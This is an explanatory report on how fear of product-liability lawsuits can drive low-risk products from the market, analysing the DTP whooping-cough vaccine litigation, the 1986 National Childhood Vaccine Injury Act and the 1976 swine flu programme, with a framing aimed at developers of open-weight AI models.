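# Liability and the withdrawal of low-risk products: the historical record and open-weight AI models

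## How fear of lawsuits can remove a safe product from sale

Product liability law lets people claim money from a company whose product has hurt them. It is meant to compensate the injured and give companies a reason to make safer goods. It can also unintentionally lead a company to stop selling a useful product, even one that does little or no harm, because the lawsuits cost more than the sales bring in. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, American companies cited lawsuits as a reason for leaving, or refusing to enter, the markets for several vaccines, a morning sickness drug, intrauterine contraceptives, raw materials for medical implants and small aircraft. Critics replied that some of these products were dangerous, or that the companies had other reasons. A similar dispute now concerns AI developers who publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, and who could face claims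 over what strangers do with them.

### What an injured person has to prove

State law governs most American product cases, and a claimant can usually choose among several legal theories. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the seller owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show a lack of care, only that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury.

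Much then depends on what counts as "defective". The Congressional Research Service's longer survey, *Products Liability* (2014), separates three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in one unit, such as a cigarette lighter whose child guard falls off. A design defect is present in every unit, because the company built the product as planned and the plan itself was too dangerous. Under the risk-utility test that most courts use, a design is defective if the harm a safer design would have prevented outweighs its added expense and any loss of usefulness. Failure to warn covers risks that the seller did not adequately disclose. In one Alabama case, the maker of a smoke detector had mentioned the danger of mounting it in "dead air space" in a seven-page pamphlet of small, tight print, and the court held that a jury could find this inadequate.

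A manufacturing defect in one lighter may lead to a single claim, but if a design claim succeeds, the maker may have to change the whole product line or stop selling it. A claim over an inadequate warning can likewise affect every unit sold with the same leaflet. Courts applying the risk-utility test consider whether a design was reasonable, so "strict" liability for designs is closer to negligence than the name suggests.

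Causation is hardest to prove when the injury is a disease. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison, so most human evidence comes from observing who fell ill, as the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) distinguishes general causation, whether the product can cause the disease at all, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's disease. Population studies test only general causation, but courts also use them to estimate the probability of specific causation, which the claimant must show is above 50%. Lawyers commonly translate this into a relative risk above two, where users fall ill at more than twice the rate of non-users, as the lawyer's blog Tortini notes in *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice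 Cases* (2014).

A court can apply the rule correctly and still make a seller pay for more or less harm than its product caused. Suppose a disease strikes 10 in a million people who never took a drug and 15 in a million who did. The drug accounts for a third of the cases among users, so no user can show on those figures alone that it more likely than not caused their illness, and the maker pays nothing for the five injuries per million users that it did cause. If the rate among users is 30 in a million, the drug accounts for two thirds of their cases. Every sick user can now meet the standard, and the maker may pay for ten illnesses per million users that would have happened anyway.

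### When the seller leaves

In the textbook account, liability does not drive out a good product. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, models a seller that spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the seller pays h after every accident, so it bears that total itself and chooses that level of care. Under negligence the court sets the standard at the same level, and the seller meets it because that is the cheapest way to avoid liability. If courts make no mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing, a strictly liable seller pays only for the harm it does, and a careful seller under negligence pays no damages.

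Real lawsuits cost money whoever wins them, and real courts err. What a seller can expect to pay per unit sold is

L = s × (w × A + D)

where s is the number of claims per unit, w the chance that the seller has to pay a claim, A the average payment and D the cost of defending one claim. The seller leaves when L exceeds the margin it can earn on a unit. Its departure is wasteful when the true harm per unit, Shavell's p(x)h, is smaller than the product's net social benefit, meaning what a unit is worth to everyone it helps, less the cost of making it. These are separate comparisons with separate numbers in them, so a product can pass the social test easily and fail the commercial one.

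A hypothetical company sells 10 million doses of a vaccine a year and earns $1 on each before legal costs, or $10 million. Fifty families sue it each year. It pays ten of them $2 million each and spends $300,000 defending each of the 50 claims. Payments come to $20 million and defence to $15 million, so liability costs $35 million a year, or $3.50 a dose. Because defence alone costs more than the company earns from the vaccine, it would stop selling the vaccine even if it won every case.

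Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vaccine actually injures two children a year and that $2 million is a fair measure of each loss. The true harm is then $4 million a year, or 40 cents a dose.

| Claims in a year (all figures invented) | Payments | Defence | Liability per dose | With a $1 margin, the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 filed, 10 paid | $20 million | $15 million | $3.50 | leaves |
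| 50 filed, none paid | $0 | $15 million | $1.50 | leaves |
| 50 filed, only the 2 true injuries paid | $4 million | $15 million | $1.90 | leaves |
| 2 filed, both paid | $4 million | $0.6 million | $0.46 | stays |

In the third row, the courts decide all fifty cases correctly, but the company still stops selling the vaccine because it has paid to fight 48 claims that had nothing to do with its product. The vaccine stays on sale only in the last row, where no one files the unfounded claims. If courts dismissed those claims early and cheaply, the result would be nearly the same.

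The company could instead raise its price, but it would need at least $2.50 more per dose, and more if it loses customers while claims over earlier doses keep coming. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes the same process for a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of expected harm. Litigation adds 40 cents per widget each for the maker and the buyer, which raises the effective price to $11.80. Someone who values the widget at $11.50 doesn't buy it, though the purchase would have left society 50 cents better off. If enough buyers do the same, the maker withdraws the product.

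### Why expected liability can exceed true harm

Legal expense is the most dependable reason that fear of lawsuits can remove a safe product from sale. Polinsky and Shavell collect estimates of the share of defendants' payments that reaches victims, and most fall between 37 and 57 cents on the dollar. They conclude that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

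Wrong findings of causation can be far larger. Shavell gives the example of a polluting factory in a district with many sources of cancer. If courts hold the factory responsible for every local case, they can make worthwhile production unprofitable. The danger is greatest where the injury is common among people who never used the product. If the invented vaccine goes to infants, at three doses each, about 3.3 million of them receive it each year. If one infant in a thousand develops a serious disorder during the first year of life, at a random time and for reasons unrelated to vaccines, there will be 3,300 cases among them. Three weeks of that year directly follow a dose, so in about 190 families a healthy child will develop the disorder within a week of a vaccination by coincidence. That is nearly four times the number of claims that drove the company out. Kitch, a law professor, complained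 in the 1985 polemic *Vaccines and Product Liability* that courts were presuming causation in this situation when doctors could find no other explanation.

The cost of future lawsuits is harder to forecast when products stay in use for decades or injuries take decades to appear. Lawsuits over a unit sold today may come many years later, under legal standards that nobody can foresee. A company remains liable for units already sold even if it stops production. Strictly, then, old claims should affect the decision to sell one more unit only if they help predict what that unit will cost, or if they drain the cash and insurance that the company needs to carry on. When a company blames a withdrawal on old lawsuits, they may explain its financial distress but are not necessarily the reason it stopped selling the product.

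Insurance smooths much of this out for car crashes, because thousands of unconnected drivers produce a steady average. Design and warning claims don't average out in the same way, because an argument that one jury accepts applies to every unit sold. The law may also vary from place to place. In *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985), the National Academies counted potentially 51 different sets of American rules on vaccine injuries and noted that few people had tried to measure the size of the liability problem. An insurer that can't estimate the odds will charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse cover, which raises the seller's costs even if claims haven't increased. Franzoni, an economist at Bologna who models liability under scientific uncertainty, concludes that negligence is the better rule for design and warning harms, where victims are numerous, and finds that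 his main results hold even when insurers dislike uncertainty.

A product can also be worth far more to society than the seller earns from it. Childhood immunisation saves about $10 for every $1 spent on it, according to The American Prospect (1991), while the returns to vaccine makers are limited and uncertain. Part of the benefit goes to unvaccinated neighbours, who are less likely to catch the disease but pay the maker nothing that could help cover the cost of a lawsuit. Kitch calculated that one childhood vaccine, at its old wholesale price of about 10 cents a dose, had brought in about $900,000 a year, less than a single jury had awarded one child. A developer that gives its product away has no margin from it to cover claims.

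### When more care does not lower the bill

Liability makes a product safer only if a seller can expect to pay less by taking more care. If fifty families will sue the vaccine maker in the invented example no matter how it changes the vaccine, the $3.50 works like a tax on each dose. Shavell gives the example of accidents that no amount of care would prevent. Lawsuits can't prevent such accidents, but under strict liability a victim still has reason to sue whenever the claim will bring in more than it costs.

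When liability raises a product's price, buyers are in effect purchasing a liability insurance policy bundled with the product, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But they may value that policy at less than it adds to the price. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a child's bicycle helmet that costs $5 more because its maker may have to pay for pain and suffering. If parents value that cover at $1, their net benefit from buying the helmet falls by $4, and some will go without.

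A tax on a risky product, such as liability, can still be useful. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, start with buyers who underrate a drug's dangers and so take too much of it. Liability then helps by pushing the maker towards safety and raising the price towards the drug's real cost. They then add the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sets a minimum level of safety and tells buyers what it has learned. If that minimum is stricter than anything the maker would have chosen for fear of lawsuits, liability adds no safety. It only raises the price, and some patients who would have benefited go without the drug. If fear of lawsuits would have pushed the maker beyond the minimum, removing liability lowers both price and safety, and the model gives no general answer about which matters more.

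Polinsky and Shavell calculate that, with a straight-line demand curve and legal costs equal to what victims receive, the price signal does more good than harm only if buyers underestimate the risk by more than half or overestimate it by more than double. They doubt that buyers of widely sold goods are usually so wrong. People who quote their scepticism tend to omit its limits. Their calculation leaves out fairness, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks a company simply owes redress to those it injures. They also think the case for liability is stronger for niche products, which regulators and the press watch less closely, and stronger still for harm to strangers, who were never customers and so cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere.

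### Firms too poor to pay

The discussion so far concerns over-deterrence, in which liability stops an activity whose benefits exceed its harms. Theory also predicts the opposite failure, in which liability deters too little. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. A $100,000 judgment would take no more from that person than a $30,000 one. A utility with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. Such firms also won't willingly insure, for the same reason that the person with $30,000 wouldn't: 70% of the premium on a full $100,000 policy would cover losses that person would never have to pay.

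Legislators can require anyone entering a dangerous trade to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also shut out firms that are merely poor, and that compulsory insurance gives firms less reason to be careful when the insurer can't see how careful they are. Liability also falls short because some victims never discover who hurt them and others have losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

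Both failures can occur in the same market, because the companies with the most to lose leave first. Kitch imagined that vaccine production might end up with an underfunded corporation owned by entrepreneurial lawyers hardened to litigation. Heavy liability would then have replaced the sellers best able to compensate injured people with one that could not.

### Four questions for each case

A company that says it stopped selling a product because of lawsuits may be right, mistaken or making excuses, and L is seldom public. Four questions help to determine which is true.

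1. How large was the true risk? The best evidence often arrives years after the verdicts, and a company can fairly be judged only on what it could have known when it sold the product. Whether society lost by the withdrawal depends on the later evidence.
2. Did liability cause the withdrawal? Sales may already have been falling, or a better rival may have appeared. It helps to know whether costs rose before the exit, whether insurers pulled out, and whether competitors facing the same claims stayed.
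3. What reform followed? Legislators have several terms in the formula to work on. A cap on damages lowers A, a time limit on suits lowers s, and a compensation fund can take most claims away from the seller altogether.
4. What happened next? If liability was the cause and the reform reduced it, sellers should return or prices should fall. Injuries matter as much, since a reform that brings back the product and its accidents together may have removed a deterrent that was working.

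## Whooping cough vaccine and the 1986 compensation program

In the early 1980s, American doctors gave children about 15 million doses a year of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). *DTP Vaccine Related Injury* (Murray, 1987) cites an estimate by two scientists at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that whooping cough would kill 457 Americans a year without the vaccine and 44 with it. In the same years, hundreds of families sued DTP manufacturers, typically because they believed the vaccine had left a healthy child with brain damage.

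### The scare and the lawsuits

The alarm started in Britain in 1974, when doctors described 36 children who had suffered severe neurological complications after receiving the DTP vaccine. Because the doctors had started from cases of illness, they could not show how many of the children would have fallen ill anyway. The press carried the families' stories, parents formed a campaigning association, and immunisation rates dropped. According to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review, the first of three major British epidemics of whooping cough broke out soon afterwards. American opinion began to shift in 1982, when NBC broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary alleging that the vaccine caused seizures and permanent brain damage. American parents founded their own group, Dissatisfied Parents Together.

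Alan Hinman, a CDC physician, published a count of the lawsuits in 1986. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that the three companies then selling DTP had received 4 suits in 1980 and 73 in 1984, and that the average sum claimed had risen from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (Vaxopedia, 2019) quotes a passage in which Hinman put the total claimed in 1984 at $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales at the market price of $2.80 a dose.

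Claims averaging $46.5 million across 73 suits would total $3.4 billion, not $1.3 billion. The likely reason for the gap is that many complaints don't specify an amount, and Murray calls $46.5 million the average "specified" claim. Both the total and the average probably cover only the suits that did specify one, or about 28 ($1.3 billion divided by $46.5 million).

The sums claimed are a poor guide to cost, because a lawyer can ask for any amount. In 1984 an Idaho jury awarded $1.2 million to the parents of a child who developed a rare brain disorder after a DTP shot made by Lederle, the largest supplier. Other families settled for between $600,000 and $4.3 million, and companies often asked the court to seal the record. The economist Richard Manning, whose work Philipson and colleagues summarise, found that the average payment on a vaccine injury claim between 1980 and 1985 was about $420,000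 in 2008 dollars. He also estimated that companies spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a patient, far more than the one dollar that Polinsky and Shavell give for litigation in general. If Manning is right, DTP makers were in the same position as the hypothetical company that goes broke defending itself.

Under a widely followed commentary on strict liability, a properly made vaccine with a proper warning is not defective just because some risk is unavoidable. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) traces how two federal appeal decisions weakened that protection. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a Texas girl developed polio after taking an oral polio vaccine at a county clinic. Experts testified that the virus was probably a natural strain, and Wyeth had printed a warning in the package, but the court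 held the company liable because nobody had passed the warning on to her parents. In 1977 the same court upheld a verdict against Lederle in a case where a private paediatrician had read the package warning but thought it too vague to pass on. The Council observed that a sceptical lawyer could conclude that manufacturers would have to pay either way.

### The shortage of 1984

Wyeth and Connaught, two of the three suppliers, then withdrew from the DTP market, leaving only Lederle to supply the country. In 1984 Lederle ran into production difficulties and could not meet demand. It also announced that it was having trouble renewing its liability insurance.

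Murray attributes the withdrawals to large jury awards and insurers' reluctance to cover them. Her evidence is 1985 Senate testimony from company executives who were lobbying for a law to protect them, so it deserves some caution. But the order of events supports their account. Lawsuits rose first, then insurers became reluctant, and then the companies withdrew a vaccine that the government still wanted every child to have.

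The market adjusted to liability partly through exit and partly through price. Only Wyeth left permanently. Connaught was selling DTP again by 1987, before the federal compensation program opened. Lederle's list price reached $11.40 a dose in 1986, about four times the market price of $2.80 two years earlier. The higher price may let a seller stay in business when it expects to pay several dollars a dose in liability, which it could not do at $2.80. Parents, insurers and public clinics had little choice but to buy, because states required the vaccine for school.

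### How dangerous was the vaccine?

The pertussis component of DTP consisted of whole killed bacteria and caused unpleasant reactions. About half of the children who received DTP had a sore arm or leg, fever or drowsiness, which was five times the rate after DT, a vaccine without the pertussis component. The medical reference work *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* also reports that 3% to 4% cried persistently for an hour or more. Around 0.06% of children had a seizure brought on by fever, and a similar share went limp and unresponsive for several hours. The children recovered from these episodes, which terrified their parents.

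The claim of lasting brain damage rested mainly on the National Childhood Encephalopathy Study, which British government advisers launched after the 1974 scare. Researchers checked whether young children hospitalized with sudden, serious neurological illness were more likely than other children of the same age to have recently received a dose of DTP. In 1981 they estimated that the vaccine caused lasting damage about once in 310,000 doses. At 15 million doses a year, this would mean about 48 American children a year. By the CDC scientists' figures, the vaccine prevented about 413 deaths a year, so it would have been well worth using even if the estimate had been correct.

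Campaigners circulated a much higher rate, one death or permanent injury in 1,750. Murray repeats it from the 1985 book *A Shot in the Dark*, which drew it from a study at the University of California, Los Angeles. One in 1,750 is 0.06%, the rate of fever seizures and of limp spells. Temporary reactions seem to have been retold as permanent injuries.

The British estimate also looked weaker once examined, because it depended on a handful of children. In 1988 the High Court in London, in *Loveday*, and the Supreme Court of Ontario, in *Rothwell*, each heard the scientific evidence at length and found it insufficient to show that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage. In 1994, however, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence consistent with lasting harm in the few children who fell seriously ill within a week of a dose, although it could not tell whether the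 vaccine was the underlying cause.

Researchers later found a better, genetic explanation for many cases. Dravet syndrome is a severe form of epilepsy that usually results from a mutation in a gene for sodium channels, which nerve cells use to send signals. Affected infants develop normally at first, and a fever from any source can set off their first seizure. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 people whose doctors had blamed a vaccine for their brain disease and found mutations in this gene in 11 of them. Fever after a DTP shot had probably revealed a disorder these children already had.

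The vaccine did cause seizures, and no study can exclude a very rare harm, so Vaxopedia slightly overstates the case in saying that researchers cleared the vaccine of all the serious reactions behind the lawsuits. Still, the risk of lasting damage was close to zero, and much lower than juries had been led to believe. No company could have proved this in court in 1984, because nobody had yet found the gene.

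### How the compensation program works

Parents and manufacturers both wanted a federal compensation fund, but they disagreed about whether families should keep the right to sue. Manufacturers opposed a 1985 bill that preserved it, and Dissatisfied Parents Together opposed a rival bill that removed it. In November 1986 Congress passed a compromise, the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, as part of *Public Law 99–660*. The program opened on 1 October 1988.

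An injured person, or the parent of an injured child, must file a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims before they can sue the manufacturer. The opposing party is the Health Secretary, represented by Justice Department lawyers, and the manufacturer takes no part. An official called a special master hears the evidence and decides the case without a jury.

The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault, and may not have to prove causation either. The government publishes a table of vaccines, the injuries it associates with each, and the period in which each injury should appear. If a petitioner's injury is in the table and began within the period, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Anyone with a different injury, or a later one, has to prove causation with medical evidence.

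A successful petitioner receives medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also limited to $250,000. The program pays lawyers even for failed claims that met minimal standards, so families can find a lawyer without offering a share of the award.

An excise tax on each dose funds the compensation. Congress at first matched the tax to each vaccine's expected liability: $4.56 for DTP, $4.44 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR), 29 cents for oral polio vaccine and 6 cents for DT. The $4.50 difference between the DTP and DT taxes implies that Congress expected the pertussis component to cost that much per dose in compensation. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose covers, so a three-disease vaccine now carries a $2.25 tax regardless of how many claims it attracts.

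After the special master rules, a petitioner who accepts the decision gives up any right to sue the manufacturer. A petitioner who rejects it can sue in an ordinary court, but with fewer arguments available. They cannot claim, as the parents in *Reyes* did, that the company should have warned the patient directly.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the 1986 Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Claims over manufacturing mistakes remain possible. Hannah Bruesewitz had developed seizures as an infant in 1992 after a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine. After the program rejected her claim, her parents sued Wyeth, which by then owned Lederle, arguing that the company could have sold a safer design. The Idaho jury had accepted much the same argument in 1984. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling left no one to make sure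 that companies improved their vaccines as science advanced.

### Prices and lawsuits after the Act

Prices rose at first. Lederle had been adding a liability charge to each dose, and when the tax took effect in January 1988 it only halved the charge, to $2.62, so its customers were paying for liability twice. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported from a Senate hearing that March that the price had gone up by about 25%. When Senator Dale Bumpers said he was appalled, Lederle's president replied that hundreds of suits were still pending and that the company would cut its price when it saw fewer of them.

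In November 1990 Ron Saldarini, who by then ran Lederle, told a federal advisory commission that the company had lowered the price of its whooping cough vaccine four times. The Pink Sheet printed his figures.

| | 1986 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Lederle's price per dose, before tax | $11.40 | $5.41 |
| Excise tax | none | $4.56 |
| Price including tax | $11.40 | $9.97 |
| New suits against DTP suppliers | 255 | perhaps fewer than 25 by late November |

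Lederle's price fell by 52%, but buyers paid only 13% less because the tax offset about three quarters of the reduction. The program had moved most of the cost of compensation into a public fund. About 80% of the people with pending DTP suits had chosen the program, while another 50 stayed in court. Lederle had spent $48 million on settlements in three years. Connaught cut its price by 59% and gave the same reason.

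Company statements are weak evidence of motive, but Manning had found a way to test them by comparing the prices of DT and DTP. The two vaccines are nearly the same product, and the pertussis component costs very little to make. Until 1982 their prices stayed within a few cents of each other. The lawsuits concerned only the pertussis component, so Manning treated the price gap that opened after 1982 as the cost of liability. By 1986 the gap had reached $14.58 in 2008 dollars, nearly 96% of the price of DTP. Philipson and colleagues extended the comparison and found that the pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995, from $11.78 to $7.73, while the price of DT rose slightly. A general fall in production costs would have lowered both prices.

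This is good evidence that liability drove the price up and that the Act brought it partly down. Whether liability explains the whole gap between DTP and DT prices is less certain. Seven years after the program opened, when there were few new suits, DTP still cost several times as much as DT. Lederle may have kept its price high to cover old claims. Wyeth's exit had also reduced the number of sellers from three to two, and weaker competition can keep prices higher.

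The price evidence for other vaccines is weaker. Philipson and colleagues report falls of 22% to 31% for vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, after adjusting for inflation. But a price that stayed the same in dollars from 1988 to 1995 would have fallen by about 22% on that measure. According to the Pink Sheet, Merck, which made MMR, said in 1988 that it had never collected a liability charge because its insurance covered all its products together. Its MMR price still rose from $15.15 in 1986 to $24.11 in 1990.

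Manning also studied how the high prices affected vaccination. If parents valued the right to compensation that came with a dose, they should have become keener to vaccinate as liability grew. He found no sign of this, and estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunised against polio and the three DTP diseases. The scare may account for some of this, since a parent who had watched *Vaccine Roulette* might have refused even a free dose. But it can't easily explain missed polio vaccinations, and liability plausibly reduced immunisation even if the figure of a million is uncertain.

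### Did the Act increase supply?

Kim and colleagues studied output directly, using CDC records of the doses that manufacturers distributed between 1980 and 1995. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in vaccines the Act covered with the change in similar vaccines it did not. The covered vaccines in their data were DTP, the children's version of DT, MMR and oral polio vaccine. After the Act took effect, their output rose by about 4 million doses a year per vaccine relative to the uncovered ones. The increase was statistically significant only from the third year. The researchers found no significant effect on prices or clinical trials.

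Kim and colleagues then ran the same test on two expansions of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Medicare began to cover hepatitis B vaccine for people at risk in 1984 and flu vaccine in 1993. Output rose by as much as 20 million doses a year, and companies ran about three more clinical trials per vaccine. The researchers conclude that subsidising demand had three to six times the effect of relieving manufacturers of liability.

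Two features of the comparison make the liability result hard to interpret. It counts DT as a protected vaccine, although Manning chose DT as his benchmark because hardly anyone sued over it, and the original tax on oral polio vaccine was also only a few per cent of its price. Averaging these vaccines with DTP would hide a large effect on DTP, which lawsuits had hit hardest. This may be why Kim and colleagues find no clear fall in price while Philipson and colleagues find a steep one. Including MMR, by contrast, could overstate the Act's effect. Around 1989 doctors began to recommend a second dose for every child, which a CDC official said had doubled demand, and this could account for some of the extra output that Kim and colleagues attribute to the Act.

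The best-known study of new vaccines, Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, found that policies to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new ones. She studied the 1986 liability protection together with two policies that raised demand, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the Act. An earlier version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, estimates the response at 5 to 6 cents of extra investment for each additional dollar of annual revenue. The response appeared only in clinical trials, the last and most expensive stage of development, with no detectable increase in laboratory work or patents. This suggests that companies were bringing forward vaccines they had already invented.

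### Fixed costs as a rival explanation

Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, attribute the loss of manufacturers mainly to high fixed costs and price competition, and little to lawsuits. A vaccine maker spends heavily on research, a plant and regulatory approval before it sells anything, but each additional dose costs very little until the plant is full. If several companies sell similar vaccines to a few large buyers, each can gain by undercutting the others, and the price falls towards the cost of making one more dose. No one can then recover the cost of the plant, and companies leave until one or two remain. Until 1993 the CDC encouraged this price-cutting by awarding its whole order to the lowest bidder.

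Danzon and Pereira tested the theory by examining when companies gave up American vaccine licences between 1901 and 2003. Companies were more likely to withdraw a product when it had more competitors or when a new rival had just entered, and sole suppliers tended to stay. Exits also became more common after the mid-1960s. Stricter liability rules, tougher FDA standards and large government purchases all arrived at about that time, and Danzon and Pereira say they cannot separate their effects.

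Unlike the liability story, their account explains why the Act did not bring many manufacturers back. There were 26 licensed vaccine makers in 1967 and 12 in 2002, when five of the eight vaccines recommended for children each had only one supplier. If lawsuits had been the main obstacle, removing them should have drawn back some of the companies that had left.

Price competition, however, cannot explain why the price of DTP quadrupled in two years while the price of DT did not. The fixed-cost theory predicts that sellers leave because prices are too low, and it applies equally to both vaccines. The most reasonable reading is that economies of scale limited vaccine production to very few companies, and that liability determined when some of them stopped making DTP and how much the rest charged. A company with a thin margin and two rivals is also the most likely to leave when its insurer raises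 premiums or withdraws coverage.

### Safety and fairness

A law that protects manufacturers could make them careless. Philipson and colleagues looked for signs of this in the federal database of suspected vaccine reactions. The five childhood vaccines that predated the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, and eight introduced later averaged 9.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Philipson and colleagues conclude that safety did not fall.

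The data can't support much confidence either way. Anyone can submit a report, nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the reported problem, and the two groups of vaccines protect against different diseases. DTaP, which replaced DTP in the 1990s, has almost twice as many reports per dose in the same data, although it causes less fever and pain. Reports per dose rank those two vaccines in the wrong order, so they will not reveal a modest change in safety. Philipson and colleagues have a stronger case on the older vaccines, whose designs stayed the same after 1988.

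DTaP contains purified parts of the pertussis bacterium, while the older DTP contained whole cells. The gentler vaccine reached American infants only after the Act had removed most of the pressure from lawsuits. Critics of *Bruesewitz* can still cite it as the kind of improvement that lawsuits used to encourage, because it followed families' suits over the whole-cell design. But DTaP turned out to protect less well against whooping cough, and a jury considering one injured child sees the benefit of a milder vaccine much more easily than the harm from a less effective one.

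Congress intended the program to be quick and generous, but some families found it neither, and by 2000 their complaints had led the U.S. House of Representatives to investigate. Ridgway, in *No-fault vaccine insurance* (1999), studied 786 contested claims from the first eight years, most of them about pertussis vaccine. The outcome depended partly on how well the injury matched the table, as it should, but also on the claimant's choice of lawyer and expert witnesses and on which special master heard the case. More than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism later added to the caseload of a program with only eight special masters. Congress also never linked the $250,000 limits to inflation, so their value has fallen by well over half.

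Even so, the program delivers money far more efficiently than the courts did. Between 1989 and 2009 it paid about $2.3 billion to claimants and $140 million to their lawyers, or 6 cents in legal fees per dollar of compensation, not counting the government's own costs. The average award was close to $1 million, more than twice the inflation-adjusted amount manufacturers paid per claim in the early 1980s. Some of the money went to children whom DTP had not harmed, because the original table included brain disease after pertussis vaccination, and the government did not remove or narrow those entries until 1995. Protecting manufacturers from doubtful claims involved paying such claims from a tax.

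The program pays few claims relative to the number of doses given. *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* reports that Americans received more than 5 billion doses of covered vaccines between 2006 and 2023, and that the program compensated just over 10,000 claims. That is about two compensated claims for every million doses.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary, called the program broken and promised to fix it. He has spoken of opening it to more claimants and giving them longer than the current three years to file. Many paediatricians would welcome faster decisions and higher limits. Adding conditions to the injury table is more contentious, and the Secretary can change the table by regulation, without a vote in Congress. An award of $1 million uses up the 75-cent tax on about 1.3 million doses. If the table came to include a common childhood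 condition that vaccines do not cause, a vaccine would be presumed to have caused it in every child who developed it within the set period, and the fund would soon run short.

A February 2026 bill went further, proposing to repeal the manufacturers' protection. Families could then return to ordinary courts and again argue that a vaccine's design was defective. The DTP cases are poor evidence for the belief, held by some supporters of repeal, that companies will take safety seriously only if juries can punish them. In those cases, juries punished companies for an injury that the vaccine almost certainly did not cause.

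The government also issued a new childhood schedule that reduced the number of vaccines recommended for all children, but a federal court stayed it. The schedule matters to manufacturers because a new vaccine can enter the compensation program only after the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. A recommendation also creates demand, and if Kim and colleagues are right, losing demand would reduce supply more than losing legal protection would.

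Manufacturers have warned that weakening the program could endanger the supply of vaccines. They said the same in 1990, when Saldarini told the commission to expect a return to the conditions of the early 1980s if the program faltered. A company may win a favourable law by issuing such a warning, and it gives up no sales to do so, so an actual withdrawal is stronger evidence that liability threatens supply. Wyeth did leave the market in the 1980s, and doctors ran short of vaccine. The equivalent today would be a company that stops shipping doses or gives up a licence. Even then, it would be hard to say how much of the decision was due to lawsuits, because the company might also be facing a shorter schedule of recommended vaccines and more hesitant parents.

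## The 1976 swine flu vaccine and the Lyme disease vaccine

Ten years before the 1986 Act, Congress protected the makers of a new swine flu vaccine from liability. Insurers would not cover the vaccine and manufacturers would not release it uninsured, so the federal government accepted liability for any injuries. The vaccine turned out to cause a rare form of paralysis. In 2002 a company withdrew its Lyme disease vaccine after people had sued, claiming it caused arthritis, although regulators found no evidence of a link. Liability clearly delayed the flu vaccine, which carried a small but real risk. It is much harder to show that liability led to the withdrawal of the Lyme vaccine, which seems to have been safe.

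### Insurers refuse before anyone is hurt

In early 1976 a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Nobody knew whether it would spread. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and the government asked four manufacturers for 200 million doses.

Before the outbreak, a CDC official had already warned in a memo of 5 January that lawsuits might drive companies out of the vaccine business, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry based on interviews with the people involved. The CDC also proposed a federal fund for people injured by recommended vaccines. Sencer, the CDC's director at the time, and Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the Surgeon General's office returned the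 proposal with a handwritten note: "This is not a problem."

Government lawyers thought the purchase contract could settle the matter by having the government take over the duty to warn patients, which the *Reyes* decision had placed on manufacturers. The companies replied that people might sue them anyway, and asked who would pay to defend baseless suits. In April, Merck's insurer told the company that cover was not feasible "at virtually any price". On 25 June, the insurers' trade association told officials that every manufacturer would lose its cover at the end of the month. The companies stopped bottling the vaccine. By late July, about 100 million doses were sitting in vats, and there was no longer any hope of starting vaccinations that summer.

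The vaccine had not yet injured anyone. Neustadt and Fineberg found that insurers worried less about large verdicts than about the cost of handling claims and fighting suits they would win (D in the formula for expected liability). Their contracts obliged them to defend the manufacturers in court, and they had no experience to help them predict how many of 200 million people would sue. Insurers often exclude a risk they cannot price, as some now do with AI. One company president said that if the public was really in danger, the government should carry the risk because, unlike his company, it was able to.

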